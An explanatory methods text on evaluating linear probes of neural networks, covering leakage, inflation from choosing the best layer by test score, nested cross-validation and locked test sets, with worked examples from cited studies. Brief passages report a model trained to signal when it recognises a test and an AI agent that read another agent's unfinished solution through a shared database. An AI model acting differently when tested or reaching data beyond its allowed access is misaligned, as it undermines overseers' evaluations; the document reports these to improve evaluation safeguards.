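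Splitting by group can also hide a real signal if there are few groups. In an early test with about 100 words, Acharya and colleagues used a probe to identify the most frequent letter in each word from the activations of Qwen3-8B. With a random split, the probe was 100 per cent accurate because it had memorised the words. When they held out words, each fold had only about 26 training words, and accuracy fell to 35.8 per cent, barely above the 30.9 per cent from always guessing the most common answer. With words drawn from a list of 6,000, the probe was 84.5 per cent accurate on held-out words, compared with 25.6 per cent from always guessing the most common answer. The tests also differed in the number of examples and the layers covered, so the comparison is rough, but both results from the smaller set of words were clearly misleading.

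### Preprocessing fitted on all the data

Preprocessing that uses test data but ignores the labels usually does little harm. Suppose a researcher standardises 1,000 activations before splitting them, so the means and standard deviations are calculated partly from the 200 test examples. Subtracting a slightly different mean makes no difference to a linear probe, because its bias absorbs the shift. Dividing by a slightly different standard deviation matters only because it changes how strongly the regularisation penalty affects each weight. Dimension reduction can have a larger effect when examples are scarce, because the test data then have more influence on which directions the researcher keeps.

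Steps that use the labels are far more dangerous. Suppose 100 examples have activations with 4,096 entries of pure noise, and a random half of the examples are positive. Before splitting the data, a researcher keeps the 20 entries that correlate most strongly with the label. These correlations average about 0.31 in absolute value by chance. Because the test examples contributed to the correlations, the chosen entries separate them about as well as they separate the training examples. Adding up the 20 entries, with the sign reversed where the correlation is negative, gives an average AUROC of about 0.98 on the test examples. Selecting the entries using only the training examples would give the true value of 0.5 on average.

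In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) probed language models for whether an answer is correct. They reduced the activations to a few dimensions by partial least squares, which uses the labels to find the most useful directions. To guard against leakage, they refitted it on only the training folds for each split and kept the right and wrong answers to a question in the same outer fold.

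### The best of many layers

Selecting by test score inflates the result even if the probes never train on test data. Suppose a network has 80 layers, and a probe on any of them has a true accuracy of 0.70. With 200 test items, the standard error of each measured accuracy is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 200) ≈ 0.0324

If the layers' errors are independent, the chance that all 80 measured accuracies stay less than z standard errors above 0.70 is

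Φ(z)⁸⁰

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. This chance is one half when z is about 2.38. Half the time, therefore, the best layer appears to have an accuracy of at least 0.70 + 2.38 × 0.0324 = 0.777. The average is slightly higher, at 0.779. A researcher who reports the best layer will thus claim an accuracy of about 0.78, although no layer is better than 0.70.

The next table shows the average inflation for other numbers of layers, again with a true accuracy of 0.70 and independent errors.

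| Layers compared | 200 test items | 2,000 test items |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | +0.038 | +0.012 |
| 12 | +0.053 | +0.017 |
| 36 | +0.069 | +0.022 |
| 80 | +0.079 | +0.025 |

The inflation depends more on the size of the test set than on the number of layers compared. Comparing 80 layers instead of 5 only doubles it, while a test set ten times larger cuts it to about a third.

Each layer builds on the output of the one before, so probes on neighbouring layers tend to get the same items wrong, and their errors are not independent. An unusually easy test set raises all their scores together and doesn't favour any one layer. Picking the best layer therefore inflates its score only through the part of the error that differs between layers. If the errors of every pair of layers have correlation ρ, this inflation shrinks to √(1 − ρ) times its value under independence. At ρ = 0.9, it falls from 0.079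 to 0.025, and the best of the 80 layers would score about 0.725.

Layers also differ in their true accuracy. If one is more accurate than the rest by several standard errors, it will score highest on almost any test set, so choosing it by test score adds almost no bias. The chosen layer's score is inflated most when many layers are nearly tied, which is also when the choice of layer matters least to the probe's true accuracy.

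The same calculation applies to any other choice researchers make by test score. Combining 80 layers, 5 pooling rules and 7 regularisation strengths gives 2,800 candidates. Choosing among random seeds by test score would have halved the measured loss of Kramár and colleagues' attention probe for Gemini.

A group split does not prevent this bias. Zhou found the layer where near and far were easiest to tell apart, refitted the probes there, and verified that no pair was on both sides of a split. But if Zhou used the same folds to choose the layer, the AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.91 are still biased slightly upward.

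### Selection by test score in EEG networks

In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (October 2026), Jeon, Cho and Suh measured the effect of this kind of selection. They compared their own network with five public networks pretrained on EEGs, which are recordings of the brain's electrical activity taken from the scalp. At every internal stage of each network, they averaged the activations, standardised them using the training data, and fitted a logistic probe with C fixed at 1.

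Let V(s) be the validation score of the probe at stage s, T(s) its test score, and ŝ the stage with the highest validation score. The researchers defined

reported score = T(ŝ)

selection penalty = maxₛ T(s) − T(ŝ)

Suppose three stages have validation scores of 0.70, 0.74 and 0.72, and test scores of 0.71, 0.69 and 0.73. Selecting by validation score gives the second stage, so the reported test score is 0.69. Selecting by test score would have given 0.73, so the penalty is 0.04. The penalty can't be negative, because the highest test score is taken over all the stages, including the one selected on validation data.

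The main comparison covers six networks, each with pretrained and untrained weights, on three benchmarks, for a total of 36 cases. The average penalty was 0.034 and the largest was 0.191. The averages in the next table come from these 36 individual results.

| Benchmark | Task | Test windows | People in the test data | Average penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APAVA | Alzheimer's disease or healthy | 159 | four | 0.075 | 0.191 |
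| BCI IV 2a | which of four movements a person imagines | 1,152 | two | 0.016 | 0.042 |
| Lee2019 | which of two movements a person imagines | 2,600 | the same as in training | 0.011 | 0.041 |

Scores are accuracies for BCI IV 2a and AUROCs for the other two. The smallest test set has by far the largest penalties, as the calculation for 80 layers would suggest. APAVA's 159 windows come from only four people, so they amount to far fewer than 159 independent examples. In 10 of the 36 cases, the penalty was zero to three decimal places.

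The penalty includes both inflation and any real loss from choosing a worse stage on the validation data. In the three-stage example, the third stage may really be better than the second, in which case part of the 0.04 is a missed improvement. The true score of the best stage is usually between the two figures.

The researchers also checked whether selecting a stage by test score could change a conclusion. People who study layers often ask whether an intermediate stage is better than the output stage. Selecting by test score biases the answer, because the output stage is one of the candidates and the selected stage can never score below it. In 9 of the 36 cases, the best stage by test score beat the output stage, but the stage chosen on validation data was more than 0.01 worse than the output. For the network LuMamba on APAVA, the stage chosen by test score beat the output by 0.006, while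 the stage chosen on validation data scored 0.139 below it.

In 11 cases, an intermediate stage still had an advantage after validation. The largest advantage was 0.202, for the researchers' own network on Lee2019. But the same network with untrained weights had an advantage of 0.183, so most of the effect came from the network's design rather than its training.

The study used two baselines throughout: the same network with random weights, and band power, which measures the signal's strength in five frequency bands for each electrode and feeds the results to the same kind of probe. It applied both baselines to four additional tasks, choosing the stage on validation data.

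| Task | Pretrained beats untrained | Pretrained beats band power |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the brain's response to a target stimulus | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Identifying the stage of sleep | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Recognising emotions | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Recognising imagined movements, same people in training and test | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The gap is clearest on the imagined-movement task, where the best pretrained network was 37.0 per cent accurate, band power reached 51.6 per cent and guessing would give 25 per cent. Without the baselines, readers might have taken 37 per cent as evidence of useful pretraining. Some comparisons with untrained networks are inconclusive, however. On the three main benchmarks, two random draws of the same untrained network differed by 0.030 on average and by up to 0.115, while the researchers' own network beat its untrained version by only 0.005 on emotions and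 imagined movements.

Jeon and colleagues describe their study as exploratory, and they added the validation rule after seeing the first results. They had also used Lee2019 to decide which versions of their own network to keep, so the network's lead on that benchmark (0.709 against 0.570 for the next best) may partly reflect that selection. This is also selection by test score, but over months of development rather than in a single search.

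The researchers excluded two other benchmarks from the 36 cases because the networks' pretraining data may have included the test recordings. Most of the pretraining collections include recordings from the same hospital archive as these benchmarks. Splitting the probe's data by patient cannot remove this overlap, so they took the four additional tasks from other sources.

### Nested cross-validation

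A single validation set wastes data when examples are scarce, and its results depend on which examples it contains. Nested cross-validation reuses the data but, in each split, scores the probe on examples that weren't used to choose its settings. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, June 2026) used it to choose a layer and a regularisation strength together.

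The study tested whether a language model's activations predict, before it writes any code, whether the code will work. Di Cicco gave 444 programming tasks to Qwen3-4B, stored the activation of each prompt's last token at eight layers, and recorded whether the model's first attempt passed the tests. The model then had up to four chances to repair a failed program, but the probe data contain only the first attempt, so no task could appear on both sides of a split.

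With eight layers and five values of C, there were 40 combinations to compare. The procedure was as follows:

1. Put a random 80 per cent of the tasks (about 355) in an outer training set and the other 89 in an outer test set, with the same share of successes in each.
2. Divide the outer training set into five inner folds.
3. For each of the 40 combinations, fit a probe on four inner folds and calculate its AUROC on the fifth. Do this five times, so that each fold serves once as validation data, and average the results.
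4. Choose the combination with the highest average.
5. Refit the probe with that combination on the whole outer training set.
6. Score it once on the outer test set.
7. Repeat everything with 50 random outer splits and average the 50 test scores.

Di Cicco repeated the preprocessing in each fit, using only the training data to calculate the averages, the spreads and the directions that explain 95 per cent of the variance. A task could be in the training set of one outer split and the test set of another, but never in both sets of the same split.

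The average AUROC was 0.881. Different splits led to different choices, so this average estimates the performance of the whole procedure, including the search, rather than that of one particular probe.

| Layer | Average inner AUROC | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0.877 | 13 |
| 30 | 0.878 | 16 |
| 31 | 0.876 | 4 |
| 32 | 0.876 | 3 |
| 33 | 0.877 | 8 |
| 34 | 0.875 | 2 |
| 35 | 0.873 | 2 |
| 36 | 0.873 | 2 |

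The inner AUROCs come from a separate run for each layer. They span only 0.005, so the search could improve the AUROC only slightly, and selecting by test score would probably have done little harm. Di Cicco suggests that the AUROC declines slightly towards layer 36 because the last layers specialise in predicting the next token, but such a small difference is weak evidence for that.

The study reports a 95 per cent interval of ±0.008, which describes the variation between random splits. All 50 splits reuse the same 444 tasks, so the uncertainty about new tasks is larger. A standard approximation for 178 successes and 266 failures gives an interval of about ±0.035.

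Nested cross-validation also made the comparison with a baseline fair. A probe given only the prompt's length predicted success with an AUROC of 0.657. Di Cicco then removed the part of each activation entry linearly predictable from prompt length, refitting this step for every split. The probe still reached 0.842, so the activations predict success better than length alone does. Even without leakage, the probe may be detecting how difficult a task looks rather than anything about the code the model is about to write.

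In nested cross-validation, the inner folds need the same grouping as the outer ones. Ben-Ami and colleagues kept matched items together when they used nested cross-validation to choose the layer and regularisation strength. Cho and colleagues grouped answers by question in the outer folds, but describe the inner folds only as balanced by class. If two answers to a question fall on different sides of an inner split, the search may favour settings that score well because of the overlap. The outer score is still a fair estimate of the selected probe's performance, but the search may have selected a poor probe.

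A single round of cross-validation is enough when a separate test set exists. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* chose each probe's layer by cross-validated AUROC and based its conclusions mainly on test data from other sources. Its deception data presented each fact in both an honest and a deceptive context, so it split those data by fact.

### When selection bias is small

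Choosing a probe's layer by test score does not always inflate accuracy much. Acharya and colleagues probed 16 language models on eleven spelling tasks, with 12 layers per model and three folds of words. For each fold, they chose the layer that did best on the other two folds. They then compared the resulting accuracy with that of the best layer over all three folds. Averaged over the models, the best layer's accuracy was higher by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task.

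This is about what one would expect. Each task had about 800 examples, so the standard error at an accuracy of 0.80 is 0.014. If 12 layers were equally good and had independent errors, the highest-scoring layer would exceed its true accuracy by 0.023 on average. Correlated errors and real differences between layers reduce that figure.

However, the comparison may slightly understate the inflation. With three folds, A, B and C, Acharya and colleagues chose the layer for testing on A by looking at scores on B and C. The probe scored on B had trained on A and C, and the one scored on C had trained on A and B, so the labels in A indirectly influenced the choice of layer. They acknowledge this and did not run a fully nested search.

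Cho and colleagues also report negligible bias, but they addressed a different question. For two of their 11 models, they compared nested cross-validation, which they used to choose the number of dimensions from ten options, with ordinary cross-validation at a fixed eight dimensions.

| Model | Nested search | Fixed at eight dimensions | Reported bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 0.905 | 0.910 | +0.005 |
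| GPT-2-Large | 0.788 | 0.761 | −0.026 |

To measure selection bias, one would compare the nested result with the best of the ten scores on the test folds. The table instead uses a fixed setting of eight dimensions, which need not have the best score, so the "bias" could be negative for GPT-2-Large. The table shows that eight dimensions was a reasonable choice for Qwen2-7B and a poor one for GPT-2-Large, but it leaves out the choice of layer. The main text describes the nested search as covering both layer and dimension, but the detailed account lists only dimensions, while the headline results use the best layer for each model.

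The bias should generally be small when the test set has many independent groups, when there are few candidates or they make nearly the same errors, or when one candidate is clearly better than the rest. Its importance also depends on the size of the claimed effect. An inflation of 0.019 would hardly affect the finding that a probe is 84.5 per cent accurate when always guessing the most common answer gives 25.6 per cent, but it could account for all of a claimed difference between two layers.

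### Validation data that lead to the wrong choice

Validation data can be completely separate from the test data and still predict test performance poorly. On the APAVA benchmark, Jeon and colleagues chose each stage on 157 validation windows, and the test windows came from four people. For pretrained LaBraM, the chosen stage scored 0.113 below the output stage and 0.181 below the best stage. Over the 12 APAVA cases, choosing on validation data gave a test AUROC 0.011 lower, on average, than always using the output stage. The reported scores are still fair because the test data did not influence the choice.

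*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, the medical question study, shows how strongly the conclusion can depend on the data used to choose the layer. It tried two selection rules besides the one used for its main results. All three use probes trained on textbook-style questions, and the table shows how far their average AUROC dropped in the other three styles.

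| How the researchers chose the layer | Average drop | Drop for Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| The best layer for each model and style | 0.095 | 0.064 |
| One layer per model, best on average over all four styles | 0.080 | 0.049 |
| One layer per model, best on textbook questions | 0.160 | 0.177 |

Choosing the layer on textbook questions doubled the drop compared with choosing it on all four styles, even though the probes' training data were the same in each case. Textbook questions gave no indication of which layers would work for clinical notes or informal language. The result of choosing the layer on textbook questions is arguably the most relevant to someone who has only those questions and must deploy a probe for other users.

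The main rule chose layers by their score on the same 100 held-out questions that supplied the results, and the researchers evaluated the other two rules on those questions too, so none of these figures comes from a clean validation set. With so few questions, the layers were hard to tell apart. For a typical combination of model and style, the confidence intervals of about eight layers overlapped with that of the best layer.

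The selection bias also affects the three rules differently. Under the main rule, each style gets its own best layer, which inflates every score, so much of the inflation cancels when the researchers subtract one AUROC from another. If they used the textbook versions of the held-out questions to choose the layer under the last rule, only the textbook score is directly inflated, which makes the drop look larger. Part of the difference between 0.080 and 0.160 may be selection bias rather than a real loss from choosing on the wrong style. Choosing the layer on a separate set of questions, once in textbook style and once in all four styles, would show how much of the difference is real.

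## Locked test sets

A locked test set is data that researchers set aside before designing a probe, leave alone until every choice is final, and then use once to score the finished probe. This prevents them from choosing a layer or a regularisation penalty by its test score. Powell, Hosseini and colleagues proposed the name "lock box" for such data in *I Tried a Bunch of Things*, because studies of brain recordings used terms like "test set" and "held-out data" inconsistently.

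Three other safeguards resemble a locked test set but protect against less, or against something else.

| Safeguard | What it does | Can test scores guide the design? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out set | keeps some examples out of the probe's training data | yes, if researchers check the score after each change |
| Private benchmark | hides the test answers from participants | yes, through repeated submissions |
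| Preregistration | fixes the analysis plan in writing before anyone sees the results | no, if researchers follow the plan |
| Locked test set | keeps everyone from scoring the data until the design is final | no |

Preregistration can work without a locked set. Powell and colleagues point out that researchers who fix every setting in advance can use all their data for the final estimate, but they cannot tune anything. With a locked set, they can tune as much as they like on the remaining data. Some studies combine preregistration with a locked set. *A preregistered, open pipeline for early cerebral palsy risk assessment* describes a model for detecting warning signs in videos of infants. The researchers locked away data from 186 infants and opened the set only after registering all features, preprocessing steps and algorithms. The AUROC on the locked set was 0.77, close to the cross-validated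 figure.

Researchers can also keep the scored labels out of probe design by fitting the probes on a different model. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained a copy of Qwen3.5-27B to print a section sign whenever it recognised a test. They fitted ten linear probes and chose their layers on the original model, where the sign had no such meaning. None of the probes reliably predicted the sign in the copy. Testing ten probes at 11 points in the text gives 110 scores, and chance inflates the best of them, but this makes the probes look more predictive, so it does not weaken the negative conclusion.

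### How reuse wears out a test set

Picking the best of many finished probes by test score inflates the result, and redesigning a probe after each score can inflate it further. Hardt (2015) explained in *The reusable holdout* that a team that changes its model in response to a test score makes the model depend on the test data. Some changes will raise the score only because they fit chance features of that sample.

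Suppose a test set has 200 items with coin-toss labels, and an analyst has 100 sets of random predictions. The best of the 100 will be right about 59 per cent of the time. The analyst can do better by checking each score, reversing every set of predictions that scores below 50 per cent, and taking a majority vote. With t sets of predictions and n items, the vote's expected accuracy is about

Φ(0.80 × √(t/n))

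where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z. Here that is 71 per cent, although the analyst has learned only whether each score was above or below one half. On 10,000 items, the same trick gives just 53 per cent. *Rip van Winkle's Razor (2021)* draws the same distinction between scoring many finished models in one go and designing each model after seeing the earlier scores.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that an ordinary way of choosing features can overfit a holdout set. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random features and a random label. Their simulated analyst kept the features whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard deviation from zero in both. A classifier then added up 500 of these features,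 each multiplied by the sign of its correlation in the training data. Its true accuracy was 50 per cent because the labels were random, but it scored over 63 per cent on the holdout set.

The selection explains the size of the error. About 504 of the 10,000 numbers pass by luck. On the holdout set, their correlations average 1.53 standard deviations, or 0.0153. Adding up 500 of these numbers shifts the total by about 7.6 in the right direction. The total has a standard deviation of √500 ≈ 22.4, so the expected accuracy is Φ(7.6/22.4), or 63 per cent.

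Powell and colleagues found the same effect in real EEG recordings with shuffled labels. A program adjusted the weights of 64 frequency bands over 400 rounds, each time keeping the version with the best cross-validated AUROC. They ran this 16 times, locking away a different 15 per cent of the data for each run. The final AUROC was significantly above chance on the tuned data in all 16 runs, but on the locked data in only one, about the rate expected by chance at a 5 per cent significance level.

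Large public benchmarks show less overfitting from reuse than this suggests. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet? (2019)*, researchers built new test sets for two image benchmarks that had been heavily reused for years. Accuracy was lower on the new sets, but each point gained on the old sets corresponded to more than a point gained on the new ones. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set (2026)* attributes most of the drop to differences between the old and new data. A study of more than 100 Kaggle competitions, summarised in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit (2026)*, also found little overfitting to the public leaderboards.

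This is only partly reassuring for probes, because the image benchmarks have at least 10,000 test items, while probing studies often have a few hundred and many nearly tied layers to choose from.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues proposed a way to consult holdout data repeatedly without wearing them out. It puts a program between the analyst and the data. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, works as follows:

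1. The analyst fits a probe on the training data and asks for a measure such as its accuracy.
2. The program computes that measure on both the training and the holdout data.
3. If the two values differ by less than a threshold plus some random noise, it returns the training value.
4. Otherwise, it returns the holdout value with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

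With a threshold of 0.04, if a probe scores 0.71 in training and 0.69 on the holdout set, the analyst receives the training score, 0.71, and the budget is unchanged. The analyst learns only that the two scores are close. If a probe scores 0.95 in training and 0.70 on the holdout set, the analyst receives a noisy score near 0.70, which uses one unit of the budget. The noise hides the contribution of any single example.

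The guarantee comes from differential privacy, a property first developed to protect personal data. A procedure has this property if changing one example barely changes the probability of any answer. The property still holds when each question depends on earlier answers, though it weakens as the number of questions grows. In the random-number experiment, Thresholdout kept the classifier from overfitting the holdout set, and the reported accuracy was off by up to 0.04.

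The basic version has a practical flaw for linear probes. A probe with thousands of weights often fits its training data perfectly, so the gap between training and holdout accuracy would exceed the threshold on almost every question and use up the budget. Dwork and colleagues note that the first estimate need not come from training data, so a researcher could instead use validation accuracy, which should be much closer to the holdout value.

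The proof also requires far more data than probing studies have. Suppose an analyst wants up to 100 answers, all within 0.05 of the truth with 95 per cent confidence, and has a budget of one. The simpler of the theorem's two bounds then requires about 5.5 million holdout examples, and the other requires more. Dwork and colleagues say that these settings are not meant for direct use, and the experiment succeeded with 10,000 examples. A researcher with 300 examples would still have no useful guarantee. Powell and colleagues add that the method only limits the error, so measuring the true accuracy requires a second locked set.

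Another approach is to give shorter answers. Ten yes-or-no answers can form only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different histories. If a false result has a one-in-a-million chance under each history, its overall chance is at most about one in a thousand. Several later methods use this idea:

- Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a competition leaderboard that releases a new score only when a submission is clearly better than the team's previous best.
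- *The Generic Holdout (2018)* returns only a yes or a no for each hypothesis.
- *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust? (2026)* applies the principle to AI agents that repeatedly revise themselves. The agent learns only whether a revision was accepted, and the method divides its error allowance among all possible histories of decisions.

Hardt considered preregistration too restrictive for modern data analysis, in which each step depends on the last. A locked test set avoids much of this restriction because researchers can explore freely on development data, although they can then confirm only one finished design.

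### A locked test of unchosen paths

Sion's *Before the Choice* (November 2026) shows the uses and limits of a locked test. Sion investigated whether a language model's activations contain information about an option the model is about to reject.

Each test case, or "world", is a small graph described in text. Actions A and B lead into separate chains of states, each ending in a reward, and the model has to pick the better action. Sion first required the model to be competent at the task. Qwen3-4B got 9 of 16 simple cases right, below the preregistered threshold of 70 per cent, so Sion dropped it and eventually chose Gemma 4 31B.

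The probe used the activation just before Gemma's answer to identify the second state on the unchosen branch, from six candidates. It gave each candidate c the score

score(c) = zᵀUVᵀe(c)

where z is the activation, e(c) is the average input embedding of the tokens in the candidate's label, and UVᵀ is a low-rank matrix that the probe learns.

The procedure was as follows:

1. Sion generated a development set and a locked test set from different random seeds. Each had 300 families of 16 related worlds, or 4,800 worlds, and the two sets shared no families, state names or prompts.
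2. Within the development set, 226 families went into training and 74 into validation, so variants of one world never crossed the split.
3. A preregistered grid covered 17 layers, two ranks, four penalties and three random seeds, for 408 fits of the main probe.
4. Sion chose the settings with the best average score over the three seeds on 77 validation pairs, then refitted the probe on all usable development data.
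5. Sion froze 16 predictors, including the baselines, and recorded a hash of each file. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file changes it.
6. Sion ran Gemma on the locked worlds and stored the activations separately from the correct answers.
7. After checking the hashes, Sion opened the test data once. The evaluation took 30 seconds and involved no retraining or change of threshold.

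The score was paired accuracy, the fraction of pairs in which the probe was right in both worlds. The two worlds in a pair come from one family and have the same best action, but differ in the unchosen branch. Independent guesses among six candidates would succeed in 1/36 of pairs, or about 0.028.

Validation selected the strongest penalty in the grid, 0.1, along with rank 8 and vector 32 of the 62 recorded, but the scores gave almost no basis for choosing. The best of the 136 combinations had a paired accuracy of 0.030 averaged over seeds, or 2.3 of the 77 pairs, compared with 2.1 expected from guessing. The tie-breaking rule also favoured stronger penalties.

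The preregistered criterion required the probe to beat all four baselines, with a 95 per cent interval for each difference entirely above zero. Sion computed the intervals by resampling whole families. The test yielded 293 usable pairs from 200 families.

| Baseline | Its paired accuracy | Probe minus baseline | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on average prompt embeddings | 0.000 | +0.020 | 0.007 to 0.038 |
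| Probe trained on permuted targets | 0.020 | 0.000 | −0.021 to 0.020 |
| Seven text features and the model's observed choice | 0.195 | −0.174 | −0.220 to −0.129 |
| Identifying other states, then guessing among those left | 0.020 | +0.001 | −0.016 to 0.020 |

The probe got 6 of 293 pairs right, a paired accuracy of 0.020. The text-and-choice baseline got 57 right without using any activations, so the criterion was not met.

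### Why the used set could not serve again

Sion declared the test set consumed and did the later diagnostic work on development data. Besides the failure, the test had produced results for individual worlds and secondary questions, such as how well probes identified states on the chosen branch. Probes identified one of those states 36 per cent of the time, against 17 per cent for guessing, which suggested a new hypothesis. If Sion had redesigned the probe in response and scored it on the same 300 families, part of any improvement could have come from fitting chance features of those families.

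Powell and colleagues give the same rule for a disappointing result. Researchers may try a new analysis, but they must reload the lock box with new data. Splitting the old data again does not count, because the analysts have already learned from it.

It is less clear that Sion should have used the locked test set when the probe was already failing on validation data. The text-and-choice baseline had scored 0.156 on that data and the probe 0.030, so the locked test mostly confirmed a known failure. Sion's reason was that the freeze ruled out changing the method in response to unfavourable development results. But Sion could have openly recorded an amendment before the test, redesigned the method and saved the locked data for a better probe. New worlds were easy to produce in this study, but researchers with scarce data should consider requiring a minimum validation score before they use their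 locked test set.

### What the lock did not catch

A locked test set protects against tuning to the test data, but it cannot show whether the target, the probe or the assumed chance level makes sense. *Before the Choice* had problems with all three.

The original target was the final state of the unchosen branch. Before collecting any activations for the main study, Sion checked what a simple text reader could recover. The check showed that in all 300 pilot worlds, the target corresponded to the smallest reward printed in the prompt, so a probe could have succeeded by detecting the smallest number. The locked test set would not have exposed this shortcut, because its worlds came from the same generator and would have had the same flaw. Sion moved the target to the second state on the branch, further from the printed reward.

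Exploratory work after the test showed that the probe often could not identify even states named explicitly in the prompt, such as the first state on the chosen branch. Other linear probes read the model's choice from the activations with an accuracy of 0.97 to 1.00, so the activations were informative. The probe was insensitive because its candidate representations averaged the embeddings of arbitrary labels outside any context. The locked result therefore shows that this probe failed, but does not establish whether Gemma represents the unchosen path.

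Sion replaced those representations with activations from the places where the labels appear in the prompt. Paired accuracy on development data rose to 0.69, but this exposed a problem with the revised target. Only two states occupy the second position, one on each branch, so identifying the chosen one reveals the other by elimination. A control that used this method reached 0.82. Adding more locked worlds would not have enabled the original task to distinguish knowledge of the unchosen path from knowledge of the chosen one.

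The next design split the unchosen branch into two continuations and swapped which one led to the reward, giving two worlds with the same chosen branch and list of candidates. At first, Sion counted a pair as a success if the probe was right in both worlds, and assumed a chance level of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which assumes that the two guesses are independent. But a probe that always gives opposite answers in the two worlds, and guesses at random which answer goes with which world, has a paired accuracy of 0.50. The correct answers are also opposite, so it is right in both worlds half the time and wrong in both the other half.

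In a simulation of such a probe, the original rule gave a verdict of success every time. Before collecting activations for the new design, Sion switched to measuring accuracy in individual worlds, where chance is 0.50, and to a test that randomly reverses the sign of each family's deviation from chance. With these changes, false successes occurred in 2.2 to 2.5 per cent of the 5,000 simulated datasets per scenario, in line with the intended 2.5 per cent. The earlier locked test did not have this problem, because its verdict depended on comparisons with baselines, not on the 1/36 figure.

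### Objections and replies

How easily a locked set can be replaced depends on the data. Sion's test capture cost 75 cents in cloud computing, and the generator could make as many worlds as needed. Medical data are harder to replace. In the cerebral palsy study, only 19 of the 186 infants in the locked set showed the warning sign, so the AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.065 and a 95 per cent interval of about 0.64 to 0.90. *Predicting recovery following stroke* (White, Saranti and colleagues, 2024) divided 758 patients into five balanced groups, locked one away and used it to compare several models. Researchers who choose the best model by its score on the locked set need a second locked set to estimate its accuracy fairly. When data are scarce and the search is fully automatic, nested cross-validation may be a better use of the data. Powell and colleagues recommend a lock box when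 people tune partly by hand.

A small locked set may have too little power to confirm a real effect. Sion decided in advance that the verdict would be "insufficient", whatever the scores, if there were fewer than 180 usable pairs or 100 contributing families. The 293 pairs were enough to rule out an advantage of more than about 0.02 over the probe trained on permuted targets. For the later design, Sion estimated that 600 new families would give a power of only 0.35 if the true advantage over chance were 0.02, and decided not to run a locked test. By the usual approximation, a power of 0.80 would require about 1,900 families.

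A probe can miss information that is present even when the sample is sufficient. The main test passed both thresholds even though its probe could not recover labels printed in the prompt. Positive controls check whether the probe can find something known to be there. In the later design, Sion required the probe to identify the first state on the chosen branch from twelve candidates at least 80 per cent of the time. Its accuracy was 39.9 per cent at first, so Sion classified its chance-level result for the unchosen branch as inconclusive.

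With more training families and a layer chosen by the positive control, the probe reached 88.6 per cent accuracy on new families and identified the chosen branch's continuation 75.6 per cent of the time. For the unchosen branch, when the candidates' own activations were identical in both worlds, its accuracy was 52.1 per cent, which is not significantly above chance. This negative result is exploratory but more informative than the locked one. However, a probe that is sensitive to the chosen branch may still be insensitive to the unchosen one.

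*Natural Ungrokking (2026)*, a study of which rules survive a model's training, similarly labels a prediction "unscoreable" if a preregistered check of the measurement fails. It never counts such a prediction as a pass or a failure.

Most locks depend on trust. Sion acknowledges that the seal was procedural, with authorisations and an access log, and would not have stopped an administrator. A hash lets a reader check that a file is the one the researchers froze, but not when they froze it or whether someone had looked at the test data first. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts (2026)* discloses that its freeze time is recorded only in a private repository, with no independent timestamp. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations (2026)* has code that will not run if the plan's hash does not match, but it avoids the word "preregistration" because the plan was never in a public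 registry. Depositing the hash with an outside registry gives it an independent timestamp, and having someone else hold the test answers gives stronger protection against early access.

Automated research needs stricter isolation of runs and test data. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents (2026)* reports that one AI agent read another's unfinished solution through a shared version-control database. The paper recommends giving each run a fresh copy of the project, with no test data on the disk. It also recommends that the experimenters score the final work on examples the agents never accessed.

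Test data share the training data's artefacts when both come from the same generator, as Sion's first target showed. A locked set from that generator therefore supports claims only about new examples from it. *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, a study of brain imaging, distinguishes a lock box from external validation, which applies the model to a different dataset. Researchers who want to make a broader claim can lock data from another source, but they should still keep a locked set from the original source, because otherwise a failure on the new data could come from either overfitting or a change in the data.

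### What to freeze and record

Before opening the test data, researchers should freeze:

- the test examples, the groups they belong to, and the rules for excluding any of them
- the exact version of the network, the prompt format, and the layer and tokens that supply the activations
- the pooling rule and all preprocessing, including averages and spreads computed from development data
- the fitted weights of the probe and of every baseline, including text baselines and probes with permuted labels
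- the measure, the decision rule and the chance level, after simulating data with no signal and the same dependence between examples
- the minimum number of examples and independent groups, and the verdict if the test falls short
- the positive controls, their pass marks, and the verdict if the probe fails them
- the secondary analyses, with a note of which are confirmatory.

They should also record:

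- the hash of every frozen file, and where and when they deposited it with someone outside the project
- the full search grid, the number of fits, the validation scores, and any setting chosen at the edge of the grid
- every amendment, with its date and what the researchers had already seen. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability (2026)*, for example, discloses that it withdrew one pass mark for Gemma on the day of the freeze, before taking any measurement
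- every contact with the test data, including crashes and reruns. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor (2026)* lists an accidental partial rerun, and admits that two clauses of its plan conflicted over whether an early reproduction could use the test data
- the result, whatever it is, and the date after which the test set can no longer confirm a new design.
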